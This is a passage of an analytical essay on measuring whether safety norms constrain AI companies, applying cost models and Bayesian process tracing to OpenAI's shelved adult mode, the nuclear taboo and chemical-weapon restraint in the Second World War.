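# How to tell whether safety norms in AI development actually constrain behavior

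## What it takes for a norm to constrain an AI company

Companies that build advanced AI sometimes delay a model or refuse a customer, and several have promised in writing to stop if their systems become too dangerous. Political scientists have studied similar restraint by states for decades. They attribute part of it to norms, which are shared expectations about what actors of a certain kind ought to do. Others disapprove when an actor breaks them. It is hard to establish whether norms restrain AI companies, because outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that loses nothing by holding back from one that gives up a lot of money.

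OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" in its chatbot, ChatGPT, illustrates the difficulty. In October 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversation to verified adults. Critics objected, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, described Altman as defiant in defending the plan. OpenAI delayed the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed it indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The company said it first wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment.

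One explanation is that people whose opinion mattered to OpenAI thought the product was wrong. The company's well-being advisers had unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees did not see how it served the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reported that a senior employee quit over it.

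The other explanation does not depend on moral objections. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The company's age check mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults, which could have meant around 12 million of ChatGPT's some 100 million weekly underage users. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. At least eight lawsuits already accused ChatGPT of contributing to users' deaths, and several US states had passed or proposed laws requiring age checks for adult material. In the same week, OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned.

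There was money to be made from erotic AI content. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) described demand as booming, though hard to track. OpenAI's revenue expectations for this market are not public. The two explanations fit the known facts about equally well, including OpenAI's own statement about research.

### Norms and the terms around them

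In *What Isn't a Norm?*, Jurkovich (2019) finds the same three parts in each of the definitions of a norm that international relations scholars cite most: an actor of a certain kind, an action that others expect of that actor, and a sense that the actor ought to perform it. Members of some community must share the expectation, and it must be specific enough that they could identify a violator.

Anything that lacks one of these parts is not a norm. "AI should benefit everyone" doesn't specify an actor, so nobody in particular can break it; Jurkovich would call it a moral principle. "Developers ought to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it" specifies both an actor and an action, and it is a norm if enough people hold developers to it. Habits lack the "ought", so an American who skips morning coffee surprises people but does not offend them. Giving to charity is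 good but not obligatory, since donors are praised but people who give nothing are not shamed. Laws also differ from norms, because a statute can be valid even if few people know of it or believe in it, and people can break one without disapproval, as when students in Jurkovich's old dormitory streamed films illegally and nobody thought less of them.

Praise for a cautious company does not show that a norm exists, because people also praise good deeds that nobody has to do, as in the charity example. The company's own explanation that it did the right thing does not show this either. Jurkovich treats the reaction to a breach as the evidence, which also lets researchers measure a norm separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain. They also have to specify whose reaction they mean, because safety researchers may share an expectation that investors and the general public have never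 heard of.

A commitment is a stated promise by a company or a state. It may put an existing norm into writing, or it may only be one organization's plan. Restraint means not doing something one is able to do, whatever the reason. Temptation is the net gain an actor would get from an act if there were no norm against it.

A norm constrains a company when the company holds back from something it would have done without the norm. Compliance requires only that the company's conduct match the norm, whatever the reason. For example, a company that promises never to sell a model able to design pathogens complies fully if it has no such model. But it has not yet shown restraint, let alone been constrained by the promise, because it could not have broken it.

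### When a norm makes the difference

A little arithmetic helps here. Let V be the gain a company expects from some act, such as releasing a product. Let C be the ordinary costs of the act, including engineering, computing power and legal exposure, and let N be the further cost that a norm adds. The company acts if

V > C + N.

Without the norm it would have acted if V > C. The norm therefore constrains the company only when

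C < V ≤ C + N.

The temptation, V − C, must be above zero but no greater than N. Suppose, for illustration, that C = 30 and N = 50, in any unit of money, and that V varies.

| Expected gain V | Temptation V − C | Without the norm | With the norm | What the norm changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 | Holds back | Holds back | Nothing |
| 60 | 30 | Acts | Holds back | The decision |
| 100 | 70 | Acts | Acts | Only the company's net gain, which falls from 70 to 20 |

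The norm is equally strong in all three cases, but it changes the company's decision only at 60. An outsider sees the same withheld product at 20 and at 60, and so can't tell whether the norm was the reason. OpenAI's adult mode presents the same problem. At 100 the outsider sees a breach and may conclude that the norm no longer has any force, although the company lost 50 by breaking it. How often companies behave well is therefore a poor measure of a norm's strength.

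A norm can influence a company in several ways. Executives who share the expectation may find a breach repugnant even if nobody would ever learn of it. Employees may resign or refuse the work, researchers at other laboratories may stop cooperating, and journalists and campaigners may condemn the company in public. A founder's purely private scruple is not a norm, because a norm has to be shared.

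A norm can constrain a company that follows it only to protect itself from bad press. Scholars of norms have argued at length over the difference between doing what seems proper and calculating consequences, but that difference matters more for judging a company's character than for judging whether a norm constrains it. Jurkovich holds that the threat of social penalties gives norms their power, and a penalty that people impose because they think the company ought to have behaved otherwise would vanish if they stopped thinking so. AI Impacts, a group that studies how societies treat powerful new technologies, gives a medical example in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. If Pfizer had infected volunteers with Covid to test its vaccine, in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. Fear of losing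 that standing belongs in N, while a fine would belong in C.

A cost is normative if it would disappear when nobody held the expectation. Losing a customer because a chatbot gives wrong answers is an ordinary cost, but it becomes a normative one if the customer leaves because the chatbot's maker did something shameful. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (AFP in The Star, 2026) describes investors weighing the reputational risk of OpenAI's adult mode against its commercial upside. The upside is V. The reputational risk is partly N, if the public believes that a company with so many young users ought not to sell sexual conversation, and partly fear of the regulators and lawsuits that a failed age check would bring.

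The feature's history does not isolate the effect of the norm either, because all the terms shifted against release between October 2025 and March 2026. In October, OpenAI presumably thought V was larger than C + N, because it announced the product and stood by it under criticism. By March, investors doubted V, the faulty age check and the unfilterable scenes had raised C, and objections from advisers and staff had raised N or at least made it clear.

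### Other reasons for holding back

A rival explanation is a cause other than the norm that would have produced the same restraint. In AI the main ones are these:

- There may be no profitable use. Buyers do not exist, or they would pay less than the product costs to provide.
- The product may not be ready, or the computing power it needs may earn more elsewhere. OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on tools such as coding assistants and drop "side quests", which covered both Sora and the adult mode.
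- Law and liability may deter the company, and they can do so even where the law is less strict than people believe.
- Government officials may press a company without passing any law, for example by putting a contract in doubt. The company can then present the result as its own caution.
- Restraint may be good marketing. A reputation for care can attract customers, recruits and investors.

The marketing explanation is the hardest to exclude, because it can apply even where a company gave up a large sum. Anthropic had finished training its first Claude chatbot by the summer of 2022. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei decided against releasing it, partly to avoid setting off a race, and continued internal testing. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo writes that the decision probably cost Anthropic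 billions of dollars. In February 2026, Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and said it had probably ceded the lead in consumer AI, according to NDTV.

That would be a very large temptation. But Amodei has an interest in telling the story this way, and the billions became visible only after ChatGPT had succeeded, whereas V is what a company expects when it makes the choice. The decision also benefited Anthropic. Many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety above money, and its policy chief, Jack Clark, told Perrigo that the company was betting that "a safer technology makes more money". The bet seems to have paid off. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the emphasis on safety with helping the company win over big business. This doesn't prove that Anthropic planned it that way in 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees and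 no product on the market.

It may also be wrong to call this a norm. When OpenAI released a similar product, the response, according to Perrigo, was a frenzy of hype and investment. A widely shared norm against release would have led to widespread condemnation. If Anthropic did give up a large expected gain, it more likely did so because of its founders' own convictions or an expectation shared only by a small circle of safety researchers.

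### Two opposite errors

People easily credit a norm with restraining a company that had no temptation to break it, as in the case of V = 20. This mistake makes the company look principled and the norm's advocates look influential. People can make the same mistake about pledges and treaties, because the actors who sign are often those who would have behaved well anyway, and many promises require little of them.

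The opposite error is to decide in hindsight that an abandoned technology was never worth having. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas lists technologies that governments, inventors and firms delayed or gave up, often when people at the time thought their development inevitable. The Soviet Union stopped work on OGAS, an early version of the internet. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological "death dust" weapons, and states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. People tend to conclude afterward that "the technology probably never was viable, and they recognized it". Maas thinks memory is biased here, because histories say much more about the weapons states built than about those they only planned, some of which may have left no record.

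Maas argues that restraint is more common than people suppose, but doesn't claim that norms always produced it. The causes in the collection vary. Cost as well as risk ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and conflicts of interest within the state elite ended work on French hovertrains. Investors in England avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas sees genuine normative concern over risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. Rejecting the hindsight error therefore makes a case a possible example of a norm constraining behavior again, but doesn't show that it is one.

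Maas also doubts that the record of past restraint carries over easily to AI. Holding back alone was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, its payoff was uncertain and nothing could be sold along the way. AI companies sell what they build at every stage. That should make restraint rarer but a clear case of it more informative, because the company is more likely to have had some temptation to go ahead.

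### Estimating the value forgone

Both errors come from not knowing V, so one remedy is to estimate it. AI Impacts set out to do this for technology in general with its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but declined because of harms that would not have fallen on that actor directly. For each case, the researchers record how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

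Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that it would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and benefit the world by roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. On these figures, nations are forgoing a very large collective benefit, but any single actor would gain far less. A large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year net, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit. Coastal cities can protect themselves with levees for the same amount or less, and Heninger finds that the net gain for oil companies would be marginal.

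The model should use the $10 billion figure because V is the gain to the actor who decides, and a benefit spread across the world doesn't tempt any particular actor. AI Impacts acknowledges this in its review of the three cases. Its biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could have captured the value.

A taboo also doesn't constrain everyone. AI Impacts reported in March 2023 that nobody was carrying out outdoor experiments of this kind, yet Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes a startup, Make Sunsets, that launched balloons of sulfur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022. A small firm founded to break a taboo has little standing to lose with the people who uphold it, so its N is close to zero, however high N may be for a university or a government.

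The geoengineering case also shows a limit of the V, C and N model. The model describes one decision at one moment, but a norm that worked years earlier may already have changed V and C. Before 2006, a taboo kept research to one or two papers a year. After a prominent scientist broke it, the number passed 50 by 2009. Opponents then stopped the two outdoor experiments attempted from 2010 on. Governments now hesitate because too little research exists to show that the technique is safe, partly as a result of the earlier opposition. An analyst who looked only at the present decision would attribute the hesitation to unready technology and miss the norm's effect.

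Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where engineers struggled to make the adult mode work partly because the company had trained its models to avoid sexual content for safety reasons. Some of the practical difficulty OpenAI faced in 2026 therefore came from its own earlier restraint.

V is often easier to estimate for AI companies than for geoengineering. A contract has a price, and when a company delays a model, a competitor's revenue from a similar model gives a rough idea of what the delay cost. The estimate should use what the company could have known at the time and subtract C, because otherwise a large market will be mistaken for a large temptation.

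### Weighing the evidence

Even a good estimate of V leaves other explanations possible, and choosing among them requires evidence about how the company reached its decision. Political scientists use process tracing, which tests explanations against the step-by-step record of a decision, drawing on documents, interviews and the order of events. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, distinguishes tests by what passing them proves. Failing a "hoop" test rules an explanation out, but passing does not establish it. "Smoking gun" evidence is enough to confirm an explanation, which may still be correct if no such evidence is found.

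The claim that advisers' objections stopped the adult mode passes a hoop test only if the executives knew of the objections before they decided. No internal memo that would serve as a smoking gun is public. Such a memo would show that the feature worked, that the company expected a healthy profit after legal costs, and that executives cancelled it because they or their staff thought it wrong.

Most evidence falls somewhere between these extremes, and for that the useful tool is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, apply it to the kind of material historians and journalists collect. The rule is

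posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

To compare two explanations, one starts with the odds of the first against the second. One then multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the first were true than if the second were.

If a company withholds a product and tells the press that it acted for safety, its statement is weak evidence that a norm made the difference, because the company may simply have seen no profit in the product. As an illustration, suppose a company under a norm would almost certainly make this statement, with probability 0.95, and a company that saw no profit would probably make it too, with probability 0.8, since it gives up nothing by saying so. The ratio is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2. Starting from even odds between the two explanations, the statement raises the probability that the norm made the difference from 50 to 54 percent.

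Now suppose that a customer offers to pay well for the product and the company refuses. Even a company under a norm might give in or look for a compromise, so the probability of refusal is only 0.6. A company that had held back only for lack of profit would be very unlikely to refuse, so its probability is 0.05. The ratio is 12, which turns even odds into 12 to 1, or 92 percent. A sceptic who started at 1 to 4 against the norm would move to 3 to 1 in favor, while the press statement would leave the same reader at about 23 percent. Under a norm, the refusal is less likely than the press statement, but it is stronger evidence because a company without the norm would rarely refuse.

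The factor of 12 applies only when the rival explanation is a lack of profit. A company that feared a lawsuit might well have refused the same customer. If the probability of that is 0.5, the ratio drops to 1.2. Each rival explanation therefore has to be tested with its own evidence. Evidence against fear of a lawsuit might be advice from the company's lawyers that the sale was legally safe, or a competitor that made the same sale without legal trouble. Repeating the same evidence adds little, so ten interviews in which an executive gives the same reason are hardly stronger than one.

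Researchers often neglect this kind of comparison. Fairfield and Charman looked at 56 relevant articles from two leading journals of environmental politics and found only 10 that made some effort to test rival explanations against concrete evidence. None asked which explanation made the evidence more expected. In their own main example, five European oil companies wrote to the United Nations before the 2015 Paris climate conference to ask for a price on carbon. The companies may have wanted to head off harsher rules or to gain an advantage for their natural gas over coal, and either motive would have produced much the same letter. Fairfield and Charman judged that the letter favored the second motive by a factor of about 2.5. After they weighed the rest of the evidence in the study they were re-examining, some of which pointed the other way, the net factor was about 1.6. The original study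 had dismissed the first motive as unlikely.

Fairfield and Charman admit that such numbers are always partly subjective, and they recommend giving a range where a judgment is difficult. On their scale for the strength of evidence, a factor of about 16 counts as only moderate. The factor for the customer turned away in the example is a little lower, so a single costly refusal is good evidence but not proof. Writing the numbers down lets people who disagree see which judgment they disagree about.

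By this standard, the public evidence on the adult mode is weak. OpenAI would have promised more research under either explanation. The resignation of a senior employee shows that N was above zero, but an employee may resign over a product that the company later drops for other reasons. The closure of Sora in the same week slightly favors the commercial explanation, because it shows that OpenAI was cutting consumer products that lost money. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). If the age check began to work and investors began to see a substantial profit, a refusal to launch would be better evidence, because it would be much harder to explain without a norm.

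## Why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Political scientists have studied this case more closely than almost any other case of restraint, and they still disagree about its cause. The most common explanation is deterrence, which holds that states refrain because they fear nuclear retaliation. Others think the weapons were rarely worth using, even against an enemy that could not strike back. A third group credits a norm against using them that is so strong that many officials call it a taboo.

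In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) set out the evidence for the norm from American archives, memoirs and interviews. She thinks nobody can explain the pattern of non-use without the taboo, but she does not argue that it was the only cause or that it accounts for most of the pattern.

### Wars in which the enemy could not strike back

Deterrence explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union were cautious toward each other from the late 1950s. It does not explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons when it had a monopoly or an overwhelming advantage, why Britain fought Argentina over the Falklands with only conventional weapons, or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan.

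Nuclear arsenals also failed to prevent attacks by states without nuclear weapons. China attacked American troops in Korea, and Iraq attacked them in 1991. Tannenwald suggests that such governments may have counted on the norm to protect them. They may also have judged the stakes too small for a nuclear reply, so this is weaker evidence of the norm's effect.

Tannenwald compares American decisions in four wars: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam, and the Gulf War of 1991. In each, the United States could have used nuclear weapons without much fear of nuclear retaliation. These cases therefore rule out fear of retaliation as the explanation for non-use, but several other explanations remain, including a shortage of bombs, a lack of good targets, and the danger of a wider war with China or the Soviet Union.

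Tannenwald uses a form of process tracing to separate these explanations from the norm. She asks what a historian would expect to find in the archives if each were true. If only material factors mattered, officials would have talked about targets, stockpiles and escalation. If a norm mattered, some would also have referred to a prohibition, either because they expected other people to penalize breaking it or because they saw it as a reason in itself not to use the bomb. She calls this "taboo talk". She also looks at who had to justify themselves, the people who wanted to use the bomb or the people who did not.

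### What officials said in private

In 1945, the burden of proof was on those who doubted that the United States should use the atomic bomb. Allied air forces had already burned down cities in Germany and Japan, and most officials who knew of the bomb assumed the United States would use it as soon as it was ready. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon.

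American officials hesitated to use atomic bombs when Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950 and threatened the American-led force with disaster. President Truman's Joint Chiefs of Staff gave military reasons: the United States had few bombs and might need them in Europe, Korea offered few useful targets, and an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department official had already warned that people around the world would react very differently to atomic bombing than to conventional bombing, even if the military results were exactly the same. People saw the bomb, he wrote, as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". His warning is good evidence of a norm because it compares two attacks with the same military results.

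A large dam on the Yalu River came closer to a test. The air force chief of staff dropped the biggest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on it, barely scarred it, and reported that only nuclear weapons could destroy it. Dean Rusk, then a senior State Department official, later recalled that Truman refused to use them. Truman gave both a moral reason and an ordinary fear of escalation for resisting the use of nuclear weapons on Chinese cities. He said he could not order the slaughter of 25 million people, and that he could not order a third world war.

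The clearest private evidence comes from the Eisenhower administration, which wanted to get rid of the norm. By 1953 the United States had 1,187 bombs, up from 250 in 1949, and Eisenhower thought they offered a cheaper way to end the Korean War. The National Security Council discussed using them seven times that spring. On 31 March the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the council that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". He urged his colleagues to change that opinion, and Eisenhower agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu".

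The government kept part of this passage classified until 1996. He was speaking to colleagues, not to voters or foreign enemies, and he had no reason to invent an obstacle to a policy he favored. The remark would have been very unlikely if no norm had existed, so it has a high likelihood ratio.

But it shows only that the normative cost, N, was above zero. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed, which suggests that the expected gain would then have exceeded all the costs, including N. The Chinese agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so nobody learned whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald argues that the taboo delayed any use of the bomb by preventing a casual resort to it. That may be right, but a delay is harder to attribute to a norm than a refusal is.

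The United States lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons, even though its opponent had none and it had plenty of warheads and suitable targets, such as ports, bridges and airfields. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Russian or Chinese nuclear retaliation mattered very little. Fear of a wider war with China mattered more, though generals and civilian leaders disagreed bitterly about how likely such a war was.

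Officials often did not get as far as weighing such risks. A 1967 White House memo listed creating a nuclear wasteland in southern North Vietnam as one way to speed up the war, but called it "virtually unthinkable". In early 1968 the American commander set up a secret group to study using nuclear weapons to defend the besieged base at Khe Sanh, and Washington shut it down for fear of a leak. Official policy threatened first use throughout the Kennedy and Johnson presidencies, but Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later said that he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, and that they had agreed.

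President Nixon had fewer scruples about nuclear weapons. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger drew up Operation Duck Hook, an attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after massive antiwar protests. Tannenwald concludes that other people's belief in the taboo constrained him, but the evidence is weaker than she suggests. Duck Hook also involved mining harbors, bombing dikes and a ground invasion. The protesters opposed the war as a whole, not this plan, which Nixon had kept secret even from his secretaries of state and defense. He also wrote that he had earlier rejected both nuclear weapons and bombing dikes because either would have caused an uproar. If conventional bombing would have caused an uproar too, his concern about one isn't evidence that nuclear weapons had a special status.

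By the 1991 Gulf War, officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. President Bush had decided that the United States would not reply with them even to an Iraqi chemical attack. When the defense secretary asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." Powell's answer suggests a strong taboo, but officials also had little reason to use nuclear weapons, because the United States and its allies had the conventional forces to win. Tannenwald acknowledges that there was never an emergency that would have forced officials to decide whether to use them.

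### How a norm can change the options

Tannenwald answers the point about conventional forces by distinguishing two kinds of effect a norm can have. Regulative effects stop people from doing something they would otherwise do, while constitutive effects shape the categories people think in and their idea of who they are. Officials came to class nuclear arms separately, as "weapons of mass destruction", and to believe that a civilized country would not use them. Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said of nuclear weapons that "we just don't do things like that".

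A norm has a permissive effect when it makes other conduct look acceptable by comparison. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. The coalition also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, which led to many civilian deaths from disease and shortages. These methods drew less condemnation because they were not nuclear.

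Constitutive effects can alter the gain V and the ordinary cost C before anyone makes a decision, as the taboo on geoengineering research did. Truman disliked atomic weapons after Hiroshima, and military planning for their use lagged. A research group that studied the Korean battlefield in 1951 found many large targets but almost no troops trained to use nuclear weapons against them. The norm may therefore have partly caused the lack of readiness in Korea. Officers' judgments about targets also followed their opinions of the bomb, with those who wanted to use it in Korea finding more good targets than those who opposed it.

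Tannenwald applies the same reasoning to the Gulf War, arguing that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because the stigma against nuclear weapons had led it to develop them. This is plausible but hard to test, because once the Soviet Union could retaliate, American leaders had another reason to rely less on nuclear weapons. Tannenwald concedes that both explanations predict the shift toward conventional weapons. Without evidence of why officials paid for particular weapons, one could credit the norm for almost any practical obstacle to nuclear use.

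### The fear of setting a precedent

The main rival explanation is that a nuclear strike would have gained leaders little at the time or harmed their interests badly later. Even a successful strike would have shown other governments that nuclear weapons were usable, and one of those governments might eventually have used them against the United States or its allies.

This fear resembles a norm because it depends on a shared expectation that nobody will use the weapons. But it doesn't require anyone to think that using them is wrong, so it lacks the "ought" in Jurkovich's definition and belongs in C. The political scientists Scott Sagan and T. V. Paul therefore describe non-use more as a tradition than a taboo.

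The archives only partly support this account. Tannenwald found that early Cold War officials often complained about the taboo but showed little concern about precedent. Worries about the long-term consequences of first use became more prominent in the 1960s and were the chief material constraint by 1991. The norm had also grown stronger by then, so it is hard to separate their effects using historical cases alone.

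### Survey experiments

Researchers began using survey experiments partly to avoid this problem. They give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of the same story. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the change in the story caused the difference.

Let A be the advantage of a nuclear strike over the best conventional one. A person chooses the nuclear strike if

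A > C + N,

where C now covers only the extra ordinary costs of going nuclear, such as the precedent. When A is zero, even someone with a very mild aversion will choose the conventional strike, so the answer cannot distinguish a taboo from a slight distaste. Raising A shows how large the aversion is. If people held an absolute taboo, none of them would switch, however large A became.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) applied this idea to the American public. They described a possible strike on an Al Qaeda atomic weapons laboratory and varied how much better nuclear weapons would be at destroying it. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when the advantage was larger. Those who still objected mainly feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Much of the remaining aversion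 therefore also belongs in C, and the part that belongs in N looks small.

Older polls had suggested that Americans felt a growing revulsion toward using nuclear weapons. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, reports that 53.5 percent of Americans in 1945 supported dropping both bombs on Japan, and another 22.7 percent wished that Truman had quickly used many more. By 2015 those figures had fallen to 28.5 and 2.9 percent. But the 2015 respondents did not face Truman's choice between killing Japanese civilians and losing American soldiers in an invasion.

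In a study published in 2017, Sagan and Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran that would kill many Americans, and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that might end it. The strike was expected to kill 100,000 civilians in one version and two million in another. A sizeable majority would support nuclear use if it saved American troops, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

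In 2021, Schwartz reran both scenarios and varied which country carried out the strike (*When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, 2024). About 800 Americans read about a nuclear attack that targeted an Islamic State weapons laboratory and unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. Another 900 read about an attack that would deliberately kill 100,000 civilians to make Iran surrender after it had already lost its nuclear facilities.

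| Target | Country that strikes | Americans who approve | Americans who call it ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State laboratory | United States | 53.8% | 46.8% |
| Islamic State laboratory | France | 54.3% | 49.1% |
| Islamic State laboratory | Pakistan | about 44% | about 38% |
| Islamic State laboratory | Russia | about 40% | about 37% |
| Iranian city | United States | 53.7% | about 43% |
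| Iranian city | Israel | 48.9% | about 43% |

The small differences between the United States and its partners are not statistically significant. In India, more than 650 people judged the laboratory scenario, and they approved of an American strike at least as much as an Indian one. Americans were also less favorable to Russian strikes with conventional weapons, so their lower approval of Russian nuclear strikes reflects their view of Russia more than their view of nuclear weapons.

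During the Korean War, American officials expected a nuclear strike to horrify their allies. Schwartz infers from these results that such fears may be exaggerated. Even exaggerated fears could have constrained Truman, because leaders act on the consequences they expect. The English investors similarly avoided sawmills because of a mistaken belief about the law. Americans' views in 2021 of a French strike are also a poor guide to Europeans' views in 1950 of an American one.

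### What surveys can and cannot measure

The public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Surveys have found American military officers and strategists significantly more reluctant than the public to use them, and members of the public who know or care a lot about the subject answer more like these experts.

Schwartz replies that leaders pay attention to public opinion. In an earlier experiment, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it. He also cites a review of 162 paired experiments, in which over 98 percent of effects went in the same direction for elites and the public. The review supports the finding that approval rises with usefulness, but it does not show that the same share of officials would approve. The surveys are therefore a better guide to how opinion shifts than to what a president would do.

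Schwartz points to research that found no sign of respondents hiding their views on nuclear weapons or adjusting their answers to please researchers, so the answers are probably sincere. But no one dies as a result of a survey answer, and a survey can't establish whether people would stand by their answers during a war.

The results also depend heavily on the question asked. In Schwartz's Iran scenario, 53.7 percent approved of an American nuclear strike once the decision had been made, but only 40.1 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Only about a third preferred the strike to withdrawing all troops, as the United States eventually did in Vietnam. Approval after the fact measures one part of N, how voters would treat a president who broke the norm, but it overstates how many people would choose to break it themselves.

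People give much more restrained answers to abstract questions. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83 percent of Americans said that another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal. People can endorse a general rule without giving anything up, but sticking to it in the Iran scenario would require a sacrifice.

Americans' attitudes toward using nuclear weapons can also shift with the arguments they read in press reports, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on a series of experiments, begun in 2019, that used the Iran scenario, concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war and that much depends on context and personality. A single approval figure is therefore not a reliable measure of the norm's strength.

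### Small, accurate weapons

People who agree that nuclear weapons should stay unused may have different reasons, and new weapons can set those reasons against each other. The American B61-12 bomb has an adjustable yield of 0.3 to 50 kilotons and may land within five meters of its target. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos with older missiles would kill three to four million people, and that precise low-yield weapons might reduce the number to as few as 700. The effect on restraint depends on what has been causing it:

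- If leaders fear the destruction of a nuclear exchange, smaller weapons make use more likely, because they expect less damage in return.
- If leaders hold back because they believe the enemy would really retaliate, smaller weapons make use less likely, because a threat to use them is easier to believe.
- If they object to killing civilians, their objection weakens as the expected deaths fall.
- If they object to any nuclear explosion in war, the size of the weapon changes nothing.

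Norms can also change as people argue about them. When campaigners condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, they make it easier for advocates of precise weapons to present those weapons as humane.

A briefing during the Vietnam War offers some evidence that officials objected to nuclear explosions as such. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described to State Department planners hypothetical devices that used a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives. The target would suffer only conventional effects, and in one version the explosion would take place in the United States. By Cohen's account, the planners were intrigued by the technology but unanimously opposed its use. Concern for civilians does not explain their opposition well. But the planners gave up little by rejecting weapons that did not exist, and the account comes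 from a frustrated advocate of those weapons.

### Applying the methods to companies

The nuclear cases suggest looking first for decisions in which the forbidden option was available and useful. Truman's refusal to destroy the Yalu dam is more informative than American restraint in 1991, although officials expressed the taboo far more firmly in 1991. For an AI company, the comparable decision is whether to sell a working product that a safety norm forbids, when a buyer has named a price and no safer product would earn as much.

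Private deliberation deserves more weight than public statements, because American governments had reason to exaggerate their willingness to use the bomb and companies have reason to exaggerate their scruples. The most persuasive evidence often comes from someone who dislikes the norm, as Dulles did. An internal message in which a sales executive complains that researchers will not tolerate a lucrative contract would be better evidence than a blog post about responsibility. The company might still have gone ahead with the contract, so approvals and contingency plans matter as much as the complaints.

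Following the same company as the option becomes more valuable also helps. A refusal that lasts through several rising offers indicates a larger N than one that ends with the first good offer. Changes in the product can show what the company objects to, as with precise nuclear weapons. If OpenAI launched its adult mode as soon as the age check worked, its objection would have been to the risk for minors or the legal exposure, not to selling sexual conversation at all.

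## Chemical weapons and the rules of war in 1939–1945

Britain and Germany both had poison gas in the Second World War. Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its camps, but neither country used it as a weapon against the other. That restraint alone does not show that a strong norm held them back, because it would be circular to infer the norm from the restraint and then use the norm to explain the restraint.

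The hindsight error that Maas describes can be circular too. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), note that observers infer that a weapon was useless because nobody used it, and then explain that nobody used it because it was useless. To avoid both mistakes, researchers have to measure the norm and the weapon's usefulness with evidence other than the decision they want to explain.

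### Scoring the norms first

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro did this for norms in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997). He compared three restrictions that governments had discussed between the world wars: on submarine attacks against merchant ships, on the bombing of civilians, and on chemical weapons. He judged the strength of each norm by three measures:

- **Specificity** is how clearly the rule defines what it forbids.
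- **Durability** is how long the rule has existed and how well it has survived violations.
- **Concordance** is how widely governments accept the rule, judging by their treaties and diplomatic statements.

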